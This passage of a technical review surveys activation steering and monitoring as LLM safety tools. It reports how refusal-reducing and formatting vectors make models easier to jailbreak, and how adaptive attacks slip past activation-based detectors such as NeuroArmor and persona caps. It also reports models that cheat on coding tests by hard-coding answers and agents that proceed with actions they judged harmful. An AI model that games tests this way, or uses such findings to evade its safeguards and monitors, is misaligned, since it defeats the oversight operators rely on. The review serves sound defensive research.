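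Steering can produce good overall scores without having the intended effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examines steering against social bias. In models with only basic training, steering suppressed stereotyped answers, as intended. In fine-tuned models, the kind that most services use, it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, and the overall scores did not reveal this.

### Fewer refusals, weaker defences

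Operators also have a reason to steer in the other direction, away from refusal, when a cautious model keeps turning down harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this on four open models. They checked three things besides the intended effect:

- **General ability:** whether the model still writes fluently and does as well on MMLU and school math.
- **Control:** whether it still refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly.
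- **Robustness:** whether it still refuses them when an attacker disguises them.

The paper compares five methods. The table shows results for the one designed to preserve justified refusals. This method finds a direction for mistaken refusals, takes out the part that overlaps with the direction for justified ones, and removes the remainder from the activations. Each pair in the table gives the results before and after steering.

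| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | MMLU | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 100% | 55% → 54% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% → 87% | 62% → 60% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% → 92% | 49% → 51% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35% → 55% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

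The last column shows that all four steered models became easier to attack. An operator who looked only at the first three results would miss this and release them all. The other four methods had the same weakness. On Llama 3.1 8B, they reduced the share of safe replies to disguised requests from 55% to between 25% and 36%. Goyal and Daumé combined each of 25 existing attack texts with 100 harmful requests. They did not adapt the attacks to the steered models, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

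Goyal and Daumé trace the weakness to the activations. A successful disguise makes a harmful request produce activations close to those of harmless requests. Steering pushes the model to answer requests with such activations, so it also makes the model more likely to answer the disguised ones. They tried adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples used to compute the vectors, but the results hardly changed, probably because the added requests weren't disguised. In the published version of the study, steering against answers that contradict a source text also passed the first two checks and failed on robustness.

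Steering can weaken a model's defences even when its purpose has nothing to do with refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to build two vectors, one that makes a model more compliant and one that makes it write JSON, a data format that programs can read. Both vectors had the intended effect. On Gemma 7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and valid JSON output rose from 69% to 81%.

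The researchers then sent the steered models 400 undisguised harmful requests. The compliance vector raised the number Llama 3 8B answered from 8 (2%) to 154 (38.5%). This model had refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests before steering, so the vector had few mistaken refusals to correct. The JSON vector raised the share Llama 2 7B answered from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that rewrites requests until one works succeeded against Llama 2 7B 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

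Xiong and colleagues also tried two other automated attacks, on 50 requests each. Both succeeded more often after steering, but some increases were so small, such as from five successes to seven, that they could easily be chance. The evidence from the 400 requests is much stronger.

A formatting vector probably reduces refusals by changing the first few words of the reply. Those words often determine whether a model refuses or answers, and a required opening bracket keeps the reply from starting with a refusal such as "Sorry". Steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens, which is consistent with this explanation. In Xiong and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the activations, steering also moved about 60% of harmful prompts into the harmless region, but this is weaker evidence because such maps distort distances.

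In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues made steering safer by including harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector. Goyal and Daumé got little benefit from a similar change, so an operator who tries it still has to test the steered model against the attacks. A later abstract of *Steering Externalities* reports the same kind of harm from vectors for truthfulness and better reasoning.

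### Does overlap with refusal explain the damage?

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the geometry of the vectors. They used CAA to build vectors for traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent the models 100 harmful requests, either plain or wrapped in one of two simple attack templates. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

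Whether steering made attacks easier or harder often had little to do with the meaning of the trait. Steering towards flattery usually made attacks easier, as one might expect, but so did steering towards self-awareness. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made some models more resistant to attacks, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests, so it acted much like a general push towards refusal.

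Li and colleagues therefore computed a refusal direction for each model from its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then measured the cosine between this direction and each steering vector. Under one of the attacks, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the attack success rate in every model except the smallest, where it explained 2%. On Qwen 2.5 14B, a vector with a cosine 0.1 lower raised the success rate by about 18 more points per unit of steering strength.

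A simplified example shows why attacks and steering reinforce each other. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along the refusal direction is above 2. A plain harmful request has a component of 6, and disguising the request lowers it to 2.3, so the model refuses both versions. Adding a steering vector of length 5, whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.1, lowers each component by 0.5. The model still refuses the plain request, now at 5.5, but answers the disguised one, now at 1.8. A test that used only plain requests would show no change in refusals.

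The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, which is few for such a strong claim. Other results also show that this account is incomplete. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction, the effect on attacks shrank by only 15% to 25% on most models, so removing this overlap does not make a vector safe. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the average change under one attack fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

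Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Both studies included Qwen 2.5 7B, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement. Ong and colleagues tested about 50 vectors, far more than Li and colleagues, but they used no attacks, and only a sixth of their prompts were close to harmful. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about a model under attack. An operator can treat a strongly negative cosine as a warning, but a cosine near zero does not justify skipping the attack tests.

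### One setting for every test

Choosing a different steering strength for each result makes a method look better than it is. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, steering raised refusals of harmful prompts to 96% with the feature set to 12, and lowered MMLU scores by only 10 points with the feature set to 10. Reporting both figures without their settings would be accurate but misleading, because no single setting gives a user both results.

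*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by choosing one steering strength for each method on separate calibration data and keeping it for every later test. Each method must then pass three gates: it must reliably produce the intended behaviour, preserve the model's general ability, and keep its effect when the prompt changes, such as when a role-playing instruction or an unusual encoding is used.

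The full refusal results cover two methods, CAA and inference-time intervention (ITI), on four models. All eight combinations failed the first of the three gates. CAA preserved general ability on all four models, while ITI did so on none. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the third gate.

These verdicts are partly due to strict rules. On Gemma 7B, ITI raised the share of correct choices from 32% to 74% but still failed the first gate, because a method must meet all three limits, on its final level, its improvement and its consistency. Ding and colleagues also choose the steering strength that gives the most control, without considering general ability, so a careful operator might pick a weaker setting that passes the second gate.

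The third gate has a different problem because it uses the worst result, which usually came from encoding the prompt in Base64, a format that turns text into a string of letters and digits. On Llama 2 7B, CAA gave the intended answer an average probability of 0.77 on normal prompts and 0.51 on encoded ones, so by this measure the method kept 0.51/0.77, or 66%, of its effect. But 0.51 is about what guessing between two options would give, and a small model may be unable to read Base64 at all, so the drop may not be a failure of the steering. Using one fixed setting is still sound, because a running service has only one.

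### Why studies disagree about lost ability

The table compares changes in MMLU scores. O'Brien and colleagues steered towards refusal, while Goyal and Daumé steered away from it, and the latter's figures here are for the difference-of-means method.

| Model | Steering | Change in MMLU, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | Refusal feature at 12 | −32.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Refusal feature at 10 | −10.2 |
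| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal feature at 2.5 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Away from refusal | −7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Away from refusal | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Away from refusal | +1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Away from refusal | 0 |

Differences in steering strength explain much of the spread in capability loss. On Phi-3 Mini, raising the strength by a fifth tripled the loss. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* recounts that the original tests of CAA found a loss of only a couple of points at a strength of 1, but worse writing at large strengths. At the highest strength in *Steering Awareness* (2025), 55% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. A claim that steering preserves capability means little unless the strength and the size of the intended effect at that strength are also reported.

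The choice of test matters almost as much. Gemma 2 2B seems to lose nothing from steering, but it had almost no points to lose on either test. Before steering, it scored 29% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 0% on school math, mainly because its answers didn't follow the required format. Goyal and Daumé count the seven-point loss on Llama 3.1 8B as statistically insignificant. They used 500 questions per test, and two independent samples of that size can differ by about six points by chance. A test can therefore show "no significant loss" even when the loss is large enough for users to notice.

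*Deep Noir* (2026) proposes that the loss in exam scores depends on how close the steered concept is to the exam's subject. Steering sentiment changed MMLU scores by at most 4%, while steering a direction for spam lowered them by about 10% on two models but raised them by 8.5% on a third. The test used 200 questions and several models scored near chance, so these differences are too noisy to support the explanation.

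Results conflict on whether steering affects larger models more. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), the same kind of vector had less effect on larger models. Li and colleagues report that larger Qwen models are more sensitive, but their averages only partly support this. Under one attack, steering changed the success rate by an average of 1.4 points on the 3B model, 13.5 on the 7B, 20.6 on the 14B and 12.7 on the 32B. Without an attack, the 32B model changed least. Most models in these studies have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to the much larger models behind commercial services.

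The direction of steering may matter too. On Llama 2, steering away from refusal was significantly more effective than steering towards it. If that holds elsewhere, adding refusals takes stronger steering than removing them, and stronger steering does more damage to ordinary answers. In *PatchBench* (2026), constant steering towards refusal, used as a comparison case, noticeably worsened answers to harmless prompts, even though the researchers had chosen its strength partly to limit that damage.

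All the losses in the table come from steering every question. If a detector turned steering on for only 1% of harmless requests, a ten-point loss would lower the average score by 0.1 points, though the users who sent those requests would still get the full loss.

### What to test before turning steering on

Each test should compare the steered model with the unsteered model, and with the unsteered model given a suitable instruction in its prompt. Every test should use the same vector, layers, tokens and strength as the service will. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests whenever any of these settings changes.

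| What to test | How | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| General tasks | Use math, code and other written-out work as well as multiple-choice exams, on which the unsteered model does much better than guessing | Using too few questions. If steering changes one result in ten, detecting a two-point loss reliably takes about 2,000 |
| Harmless requests near the forbidden area | Use public sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, plus real requests that wrongly set off the detector | Counting only refusals, and missing gibberish or evasive answers |
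| Fluency | Have people or a language model read long answers and the later turns of long conversations | Relying on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is, so endless repetition can score well |
| Related behaviour | Check flattery, bias, made-up claims and political opinions separately | Reporting one average, in which a large change in one behaviour disappears |
| Resistance to attack | Send plain harmful requests, then known attacks, then let testers adapt their attacks to the steered model | Stopping after the plain requests, or replaying only attacks that people developed against the unsteered model |

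## Steering only when and where it is needed

Constant steering alters every answer, although few answers need it. With conditional steering, a detector decides which requests the system steers, or how strongly. The average loss for harmless users is then

average loss = share of harmless requests steered × loss per steered request

Suppose a detector turned on O'Brien and colleagues' strongest steering for only 1,000 of 100,000 MMLU questions. Phi-3 Mini would get about 68,470 right instead of 68,800, a loss of a third of a percentage point. But on the 1,000 steered questions, it would get 360 right instead of 688, the same drop in accuracy that constant steering causes.

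### Who bears the loss

*PatchBench* measures how uneven this loss can be. For each model, it starts with 50 harmful prompts that the model answered. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours of each prompt. Five of the neighbours keep the structure of the harmful prompt, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. The table compares constant steering towards refusal with CAST, a conditional method.

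| Model | Points lost on MMLU, constant → conditional | Extra refusals of harmless neighbours, in points, constant → conditional | Harmful prompts refused, unsteered → constant / conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 → 0.07 | 49.3 → 26.3 | 31.2% → 88.4% / 81.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.2 → 0.5 | 70.4 → 22.0 | 18.2% → 87.1% / 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.6 → 1.2 | 36.0 → 7.8 | 32.2% → 89.9% / 67.5% |
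| Qwen 2.5 3B | 20.8 → 3.4 | 31.8 → 16.2 | 40.1% → 95.6% / 82.5% |

On Llama, conditional steering caused about 1% of the MMLU loss that constant steering did, but 53% of the extra refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If a steered request is affected equally under both methods, the detector fired on roughly 1 in 100 MMLU questions and about half of these harmless requests. These rates are only estimates, because the two methods may steer with different strengths.

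An overall average would hide this. If one harmless request in 1,000 resembles a known attack this closely, the extra refusals make up less than 0.03% of harmless traffic, but a security researcher who sends only such requests would have about one in four refused.

Conditional steering also protects less than constant steering, because it stops a harmful answer only if the detector fires and the steering then works. If each happens 90% of the time, conditional steering stops 81% of harmful answers, while constant steering would stop 90%. The loss was largest on Gemma, where the share of harmful prompts refused was 28.6 percentage points lower with the detector.

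### A yes/no gate on the prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST. It uses a condition vector c to recognise a kind of prompt and a separate vector v to cause a refusal:

h′ = h + g × α × v, where g = 1 if s > θ, and g = 0 otherwise

Here α is the steering strength, θ is the threshold, and s is the cosine between the activation h and its projection onto c. If h is (1, 3, 2) and c is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is (1.8, 2.4, 0) and s is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.7, the system adds the full refusal vector, whereas it would add nothing if s were 0.69.

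To find c, Lee and colleagues compared the activations of 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories with those of as many harmless ones. They then used an automatic search to choose the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. The search also chose whether to steer above or below the threshold, because harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones at some layers. On the model Hermes 2 Pro, the system steered when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048.

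They tested the gate on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. The gate did far worse on text less like those examples. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of math problems because the gate classified the problems as harmful and the models refused them. The paper promotes a rival method, but its plot of the gate's scores for Llama 3.1 8B does show most of the math problems on the harmful side of the threshold.

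The reversed comparison may explain this. A score close to zero means the activation is almost at a right angle to c. A gate that fires on low scores therefore fires on anything that doesn't resemble c, which can include harmless text unlike any of the training examples.

In *PatchBench*, CAST hardly changed the same Llama model's MMLU score, so a good result on one exam is weak evidence of how the gate will treat another kind of question. On Mistral 7B, by contrast, AlphaSteer raised refusals on harmless neighbours by only 3.4 points but lowered the MMLU score by 10.3 points.

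An operator can combine several conditions, for example so that the model refuses both hate speech and legal questions. An operator can also reverse a condition so that the model refuses everything outside a single subject, which suits a specialised service such as a health assistant. Reversing a condition worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others.

Timing is another limitation. Lee and colleagues describe a condition that can also respond to generated text, but their software checks it only while the model processes the prompt, according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026). This saves computation, but a false positive steers the whole answer, and an answer that becomes harmful halfway through does not trigger steering.

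### A strength for every token

A gate can instead set the strength separately for each token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, call their version DSAS. At each steered layer, a linear probe gives the token's activation h a score g between 0 and 1, and the system mixes the original activation with the steered one, T(h):

h′ = (1 − g) × h + g × T(h), where g = σ(w · h + b)

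If the steering adds a vector v with strength λ, this simplifies to h′ = h + gλv. With λ = 2, a token with g = 0.95 moves by 1.9v and one with g = 0.05 moves by 0.1v. If the damage grows with the square of the strength, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for weak steering, steering a token at a twentieth of full strength does about 1/400 of the damage.

Training takes very little data. To reduce toxic language, the researchers used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones to steer towards, and 32 neutral ones that steering should not affect. They trained each probe on the average activation of a whole sentence because they had no labels showing which words made a sentence toxic. During generation, the probe scores single tokens, which it was not trained on.

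They then gave three models prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. For each method, they report the setting that produced the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. Each cell below gives toxicity, then MMLU accuracy, both in percent.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 74.2 |
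| CAA on every token | 13.7 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 73.1 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 73.0 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 74.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 / 60.0 | 6.9 / 52.9 | 16.3 / 72.7 |

DSAS did not score higher than constant CAA on MMLU, but it reduced toxicity more. It steers harmless tokens less, so it can push harder on toxic ones without further harming general performance. CAST did worse than constant steering on Gemma, so adding a gate does not guarantee a better result. The researchers chose every method's setting from its test results, which probably makes all the figures slightly too good.

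They also steered a model away from bananas, as an inoffensive stand-in for toxic content. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man and his two sons, the model under constant CAA started writing about computer code. With DSAS, it continued the story even at twice the overall steering strength. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the model under the same combination avoided mentioning the fruit but drifted into nonsense about a text file. Gating kept the steering from disrupting the unrelated story, but it could not improve the steering's effect when it was on.

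If the probe can't separate toxic text from neutral text, its scores stay near 0.5 and every token is steered at about half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this an advantage because the method then behaves like ordinary steering. But harmless text is then steered too, and the operator may not notice unless someone checks the probe's scores on it.

### A cap that acts outside the normal range

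A cap needs no separate detector because it measures and changes the same component. The cap in *The Assistant Axis* replaces an activation's component along the assistant direction, h · u, with max(h · u, τ). If the limit τ is 2, an activation with a component of 1.9 moves by 0.1 and one with a component of −1 moves by 3. A false alarm just below the limit therefore changes the activation only slightly, whereas CAST would apply its full vector.

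Without the cap, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the paper's role-play attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Applied to those rates, the cap's reduction of nearly 60% would still leave 26% to 35% of the attacks working. (Anthropic, in its own summary of the work, gives the reduction as roughly 50%.)

The cap acts more often in some conversations than in others. In simulated chats, models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code but drifted from it when users confided in them or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such chat, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with the cap, the model recognised the signs of serious distress. This is only one simulated conversation, but it is the kind in which an intervention is most valuable.

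Requests for a particular author's voice also moved models away from the assistant persona. A novelist who wants a convincing villain may therefore get a blander one from a steered model. The paper's four ability tests cover following instructions, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence, so they don't measure this effect. The paper tested no reasoning models and none of the largest commercial models.

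Language is a larger problem. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares Qwen 3 32B's normal activations in 31 languages with the limits set using English. On average, the activations were above the limits only in English, and they were usually furthest below in languages with little text on the web. The study did not measure how much capping at the English limits would harm the answers.

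The English direction transferred to other languages better than the limits did. The study compared steering along the English direction with steering along a direction found in each of nine languages. Strong steering towards the assistant persona reduced harmful answers about equally with either direction. An operator could probably use one direction across languages, but should set the limit separately for each.

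A cap can also suppress an unwanted trait. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used one on Qwen3.5-27B, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers that a faulty test expected. The component along their cheating direction seemed to fluctuate shortly before the model cheated, which suits a cap because it acts only on the peaks. They report a significant drop in cheating without a comparable loss of ability. A lower limit prevents more cheating but alters more of the model's ordinary reasoning.

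### Refusing some flagged prompts and recovering others

All these methods apply one kind of correction to whatever they flag. *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice between refusing the request and helping with a harmless version of it.

The system first writes three safe variants of the prompt from templates, for example by turning it into a question about risks or lawful alternatives. It runs the model on the prompt and the variants, and compares their activations at the last prompt token. One of its measures is the gap

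δ = |c(x) − average of c(b₁), c(b₂), c(b₃)|

where c is the component along a direction from harmful towards safe prompts, x is the original prompt and the b's are the variants. If the prompt has a component of 0.1 and the variants have 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the gap is 0.5. For Llama 3 8B, the system treats a gap above 0.416 as unusually large.

The detector combines this gap with two similar measures and with rules that look for suspicious wording. If it fires on a prompt that looks malicious, the system pushes the activation towards the safe direction, and the model refuses. If the prompt looks borderline but harmless, the system uses the variants to guide the model towards a helpful answer.

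Lin and colleagues tested it on 2,416 attacks and 2,925 harmless prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the system did not block the answer.

| System on Llama 3 8B | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.56% | 30.26% |
| NeuroArmor | 1.57% | 22.05% |
| Constant steering towards safety | 23.92% | 33.54% |
| Llama-Guard-3, a separate text classifier | 26.61% | 9.61% |
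| NeuroArmor's correction on every prompt | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows that the method depends completely on its detector. Without one, the correction blocks everything, so a user whose harmless prompt is sent to refusal by mistake gets no help. The recovery branch can instead help users with harmless prompts. Llama 3 already refuses many of these prompts on its own, so a user is better off when an alarm leads to a helpful answer than when there is no alarm.

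The 41.56% success rate without a defence overstates the danger, because it includes attacks that got only an irrelevant or garbled answer. When GPT-4 judged the answers, 25.7% of the attacks produced usable harmful content without a defence, 17.0% with Llama-Guard-3 and 0.9% with NeuroArmor. By either measure, NeuroArmor stopped far more attacks than Llama-Guard-3 did.

The 22% block rate, which would be intolerable in ordinary traffic, was measured on harmless prompts that all sound dangerous, taken from XSTest and the hardest part of OR-Bench. Nearly all the improvement came from the 1,319 OR-Bench prompts, where blocks fell from 862 to 630. That still left 47.8% of those prompts blocked. On the 1,606 XSTest prompts, blocks fell only from 23 to 15. Lin and colleagues counted blocks but didn't judge the quality of the answers to harmless prompts, so a useless answer would count as a recovery.

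Llama-Guard-3's much lower figure of 9.61% is probably not comparable. Llama 3 already refuses 30.26% of these prompts on its own, and a filter placed around it can only add to those refusals. The 9.61% therefore probably counts only the classifier's blocks, and someone using the two together would be refused at least as often as with Llama 3 alone.

The size of NeuroArmor's improvement is also uncertain. A version that records alarms without acting on them should behave exactly like the undefended model. It does in the main results, where both block 30.26% of harmless prompts, but in a separate comparison of components the same version blocks 33.44%. This three-point difference is large relative to the eight-point improvement, though it matters much less for the drop in successful attacks, which is about 40 points.

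Scores on tests of general knowledge, school math and programming did not change because the detector never fired. This is good evidence that NeuroArmor doesn't steer the model on such questions, but it doesn't show how well a steered model would answer them. Preparing and comparing the variants made the whole process about 20% slower.

### When one wrong reading defeats both steps

A conditional method makes a mistake whenever its detector does, however good its steering vector is. It steers a math problem that the detector flags as an attack, and it doesn't steer an attack that the detector misses.

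Detection and correction can also fail together, because they often rely on the same part of the activation. Suppose a cap keeps one component of the activation from falling below 2. If a role-play prompt lowers the component to 1, the cap raises it back to 2. But if an attacker rewords the prompt so that the component is 2.1 and the answer is still harmful, the cap does nothing. Forcing the correction would not help either, because the component is already within the limit.

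NeuroArmor has a similar weakness, because the safe direction helps both to detect an attack and to correct it. Lin and colleagues searched for small additions to a prompt that would keep NeuroArmor's measures looking normal. These additions raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 1.57% to 15.60%, and on Gemma 2 9B it reached 21.80%. Attacks spread over several messages and built to look consistent succeeded 13.50% of the time on Llama. These rates are still well below the undefended 41.56%, but an operator who expects determined attackers should plan for them rather than for 1.57%.

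A direction can also cause false alarms when there is no attacker. Meek and colleagues found that the activations for cheating and for openly declining to cheat overlapped (their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35), probably because both occur when the model is about to finish a task. A detector built only from examples of cheating would therefore partly detect that a decision was near, and could fire when the model was about to behave honestly. They subtracted one direction from the other to remove the shared part.

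A second check on the finished text can catch some of the attacks that the activation check misses, as long as the two don't always fail on the same attacks. If the modified attacks get past NeuroArmor 15.6% of the time and a text classifier independently catches half of those, 7.8% still get through. If the same rewording also gets past the classifier, the rate stays close to 15.6%, so the operator has to test the two checks together on the same attacks.

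## Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task

An agent acts through tools such as a command line, a database or a robot arm. It may already have changed something by the time a detector fires, and stopping the agent does not undo the change. An agent may also run a command before writing about it, so a detector that fires on the writing can be too late to prevent harm.

Most research on interrupting agents uses monitors that read the agent's text, its commands and the results of those commands. Only a few studies use monitors that read activations.

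### A database left half changed

Suppose an agent has to move 10,000 customer records from an old table to a new one, in ten batches of 1,000. For each batch, it copies the records to the new table and then deletes them from the old one. The agent has finished four batches and copied the fifth when a detector flags its command to delete the originals. At that moment, 4,000 records are only in the new table, 5,000 are only in the old one, and 1,000 are in both.

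| Action | What happens to the records | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | They stay split between the tables until the agent resumes | A delay, during which other programs see incomplete tables |
| Ask a person | They stay split until someone approves or rejects the deletion | A few minutes of an employee's time, or a whole night if nobody is on duty |
| Refuse the deletion only | The fifth batch stays in both tables, and the agent may go on to the sixth or try to delete the records another way | 1,000 duplicates, and more errors if later steps assume that the deletion happened |
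| Pass the task to another model | The new model may copy the fifth batch again unless it checks what is already there | The price of rereading the history, and perhaps weaker work |
| End the run | They stay split until someone repairs the tables | The work of finishing or reversing the move by hand |

If the run ends here, a program that reads only the old table will be missing 4,000 customers. The operator can prevent this by putting the whole job in a transaction, which a database carries out completely or not at all. Ending the run then puts all 10,000 records back in the old table. For files, the agent can work on a copy. Neither method can undo a sent email or a payment, so the system has to stop those before the command runs.

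### Blocking an action before it happens

The system can hold each command the agent writes and check it before running it. The check can examine the actual command, but a dangerous command may look ordinary. For example, deleting a batch is correct if the agent has already copied it, but otherwise the data is lost.

Prompting the agent's own model to judge whether to stop or proceed can help catch harmful actions. *SEAM* (2026) studies the behaviour of agents that operate a computer through its screen. It put this question to models, giving them the same view in which the agent could confirm a harmful item. GLM-5.3-Flash answered "stop" in 405 of 450 harmful tasks, but as an agent it confirmed the item in 164 of those 405. Across five configurations, agents went ahead in 16% to 68% of the cases where the model answered "stop".

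A model can therefore recognise harm and still cause it, so detecting that recognition does not necessarily predict what the agent will do. Asking the question separately and obeying the answer would have blocked 164 of GLM's 202 harmful confirmations. These counts cover only harmful tasks, so they don't show how many harmless actions this method would block.

A probe might give an earlier warning by detecting an action before the model writes it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, presented at ICML 2026) tested this idea on the internal states of three models and got three negative results.

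- **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:** They used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original (an AUROC of 1.000). It never crossed its threshold in 143 contexts checked just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe course of action.
- **Llama 3.1 8B:** The model's activations revealed the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another brought no gain in five of six combinations.
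- **Gemma 3 27B:** Directions for emotions made sense as descriptions of a blackmail scenario. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the model's states were indistinguishable until the first difference. Steering with the emotion directions also looked less specific once the researchers compared it with steering along unrelated directions, such as those for cats or the weather.

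The Gemma result is expected, because two runs with the same text so far have the same activations. If the agent's choice depends on a tool result it has not yet received, or on the random selection of a token, a probe can at best estimate in advance how likely the harmful action is.

A probe that detects a tempting situation will also interrupt an agent that would have behaved well. If an agent meets the same situation 100 times and misbehaves in ten of them, the probe fires all 100 times, and 90 of the alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the system check the next command more carefully, but not if it ends the run. To find out whether a probe detects the situation or the misbehaviour, the operator has to test it on cases from the same situation where the agent sometimes misbehaves and sometimes doesn't.

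Training on such cases may also produce a better probe. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), probes trained to recognise how the test cases were constructed reproduced the negative result. The same kinds of probe did give an advance signal when retrained to recognise whether the model commits to the action, scoring 0.85 on 240 cases. Advance warning is therefore possible in some settings, but holding the written command is still safer than relying on a forecast.

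### Predicting failure is not enough

Other monitors try to predict whether the agent will fail its task, so that the system can stop or correct it early. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) predicts failure from the order of an agent's actions, with an AUROC of up to 0.94. As with the probe that judged math solutions, a monitor can get such a score largely by recognising hard tasks.

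Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved the first in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. Scoring every attempt by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but predicts no better than chance which attempts at the same task will fail. Early in a run, the monitors they tested had a within-task AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55, whether they used the agent's behaviour or its internal states. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

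The right response also depends on why the agent is failing. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, argue that the system should stop or ask a person if the task is too hard, switch to a stronger model if the current one is too weak, and retry if the attempt just went badly. The monitors they tested, which relied on the agent's behaviour, could not distinguish these causes. Of the 994 failures in their data on seven models and 500 programming tasks, 448 were on tasks that none of the models solved, so switching among them could not have helped.

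Passing every failed task to a fixed second model raised the success rate by 6.9 points, assuming the system recognised every failure. Choosing the most suitable model for each task in advance added only 0.4 points. Most of the benefit of switching therefore came from having a second attempt.

Developers can teach a monitor when a handover helps by training it on the results of handing over. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated household tasks to the same point, then compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. No threshold on that prediction could separate the cases that called for a handover from those that called for quitting well.

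They then trained a controller on the outcomes of each action, using features of the run so far. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to the stronger model, GPT-5.4, 35% of the time, and the agent succeeded in 45% of tasks. With a controller that acted on predicted failure, the handover rate was 48%, but the agent succeeded in only 37% of tasks. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions.

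Interrupting can also ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a small language model that reads an agent's behaviour and predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

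| Agent and test | No interruption | Undo the last action | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, questions that need several sources | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B, the same questions | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7, the same questions | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
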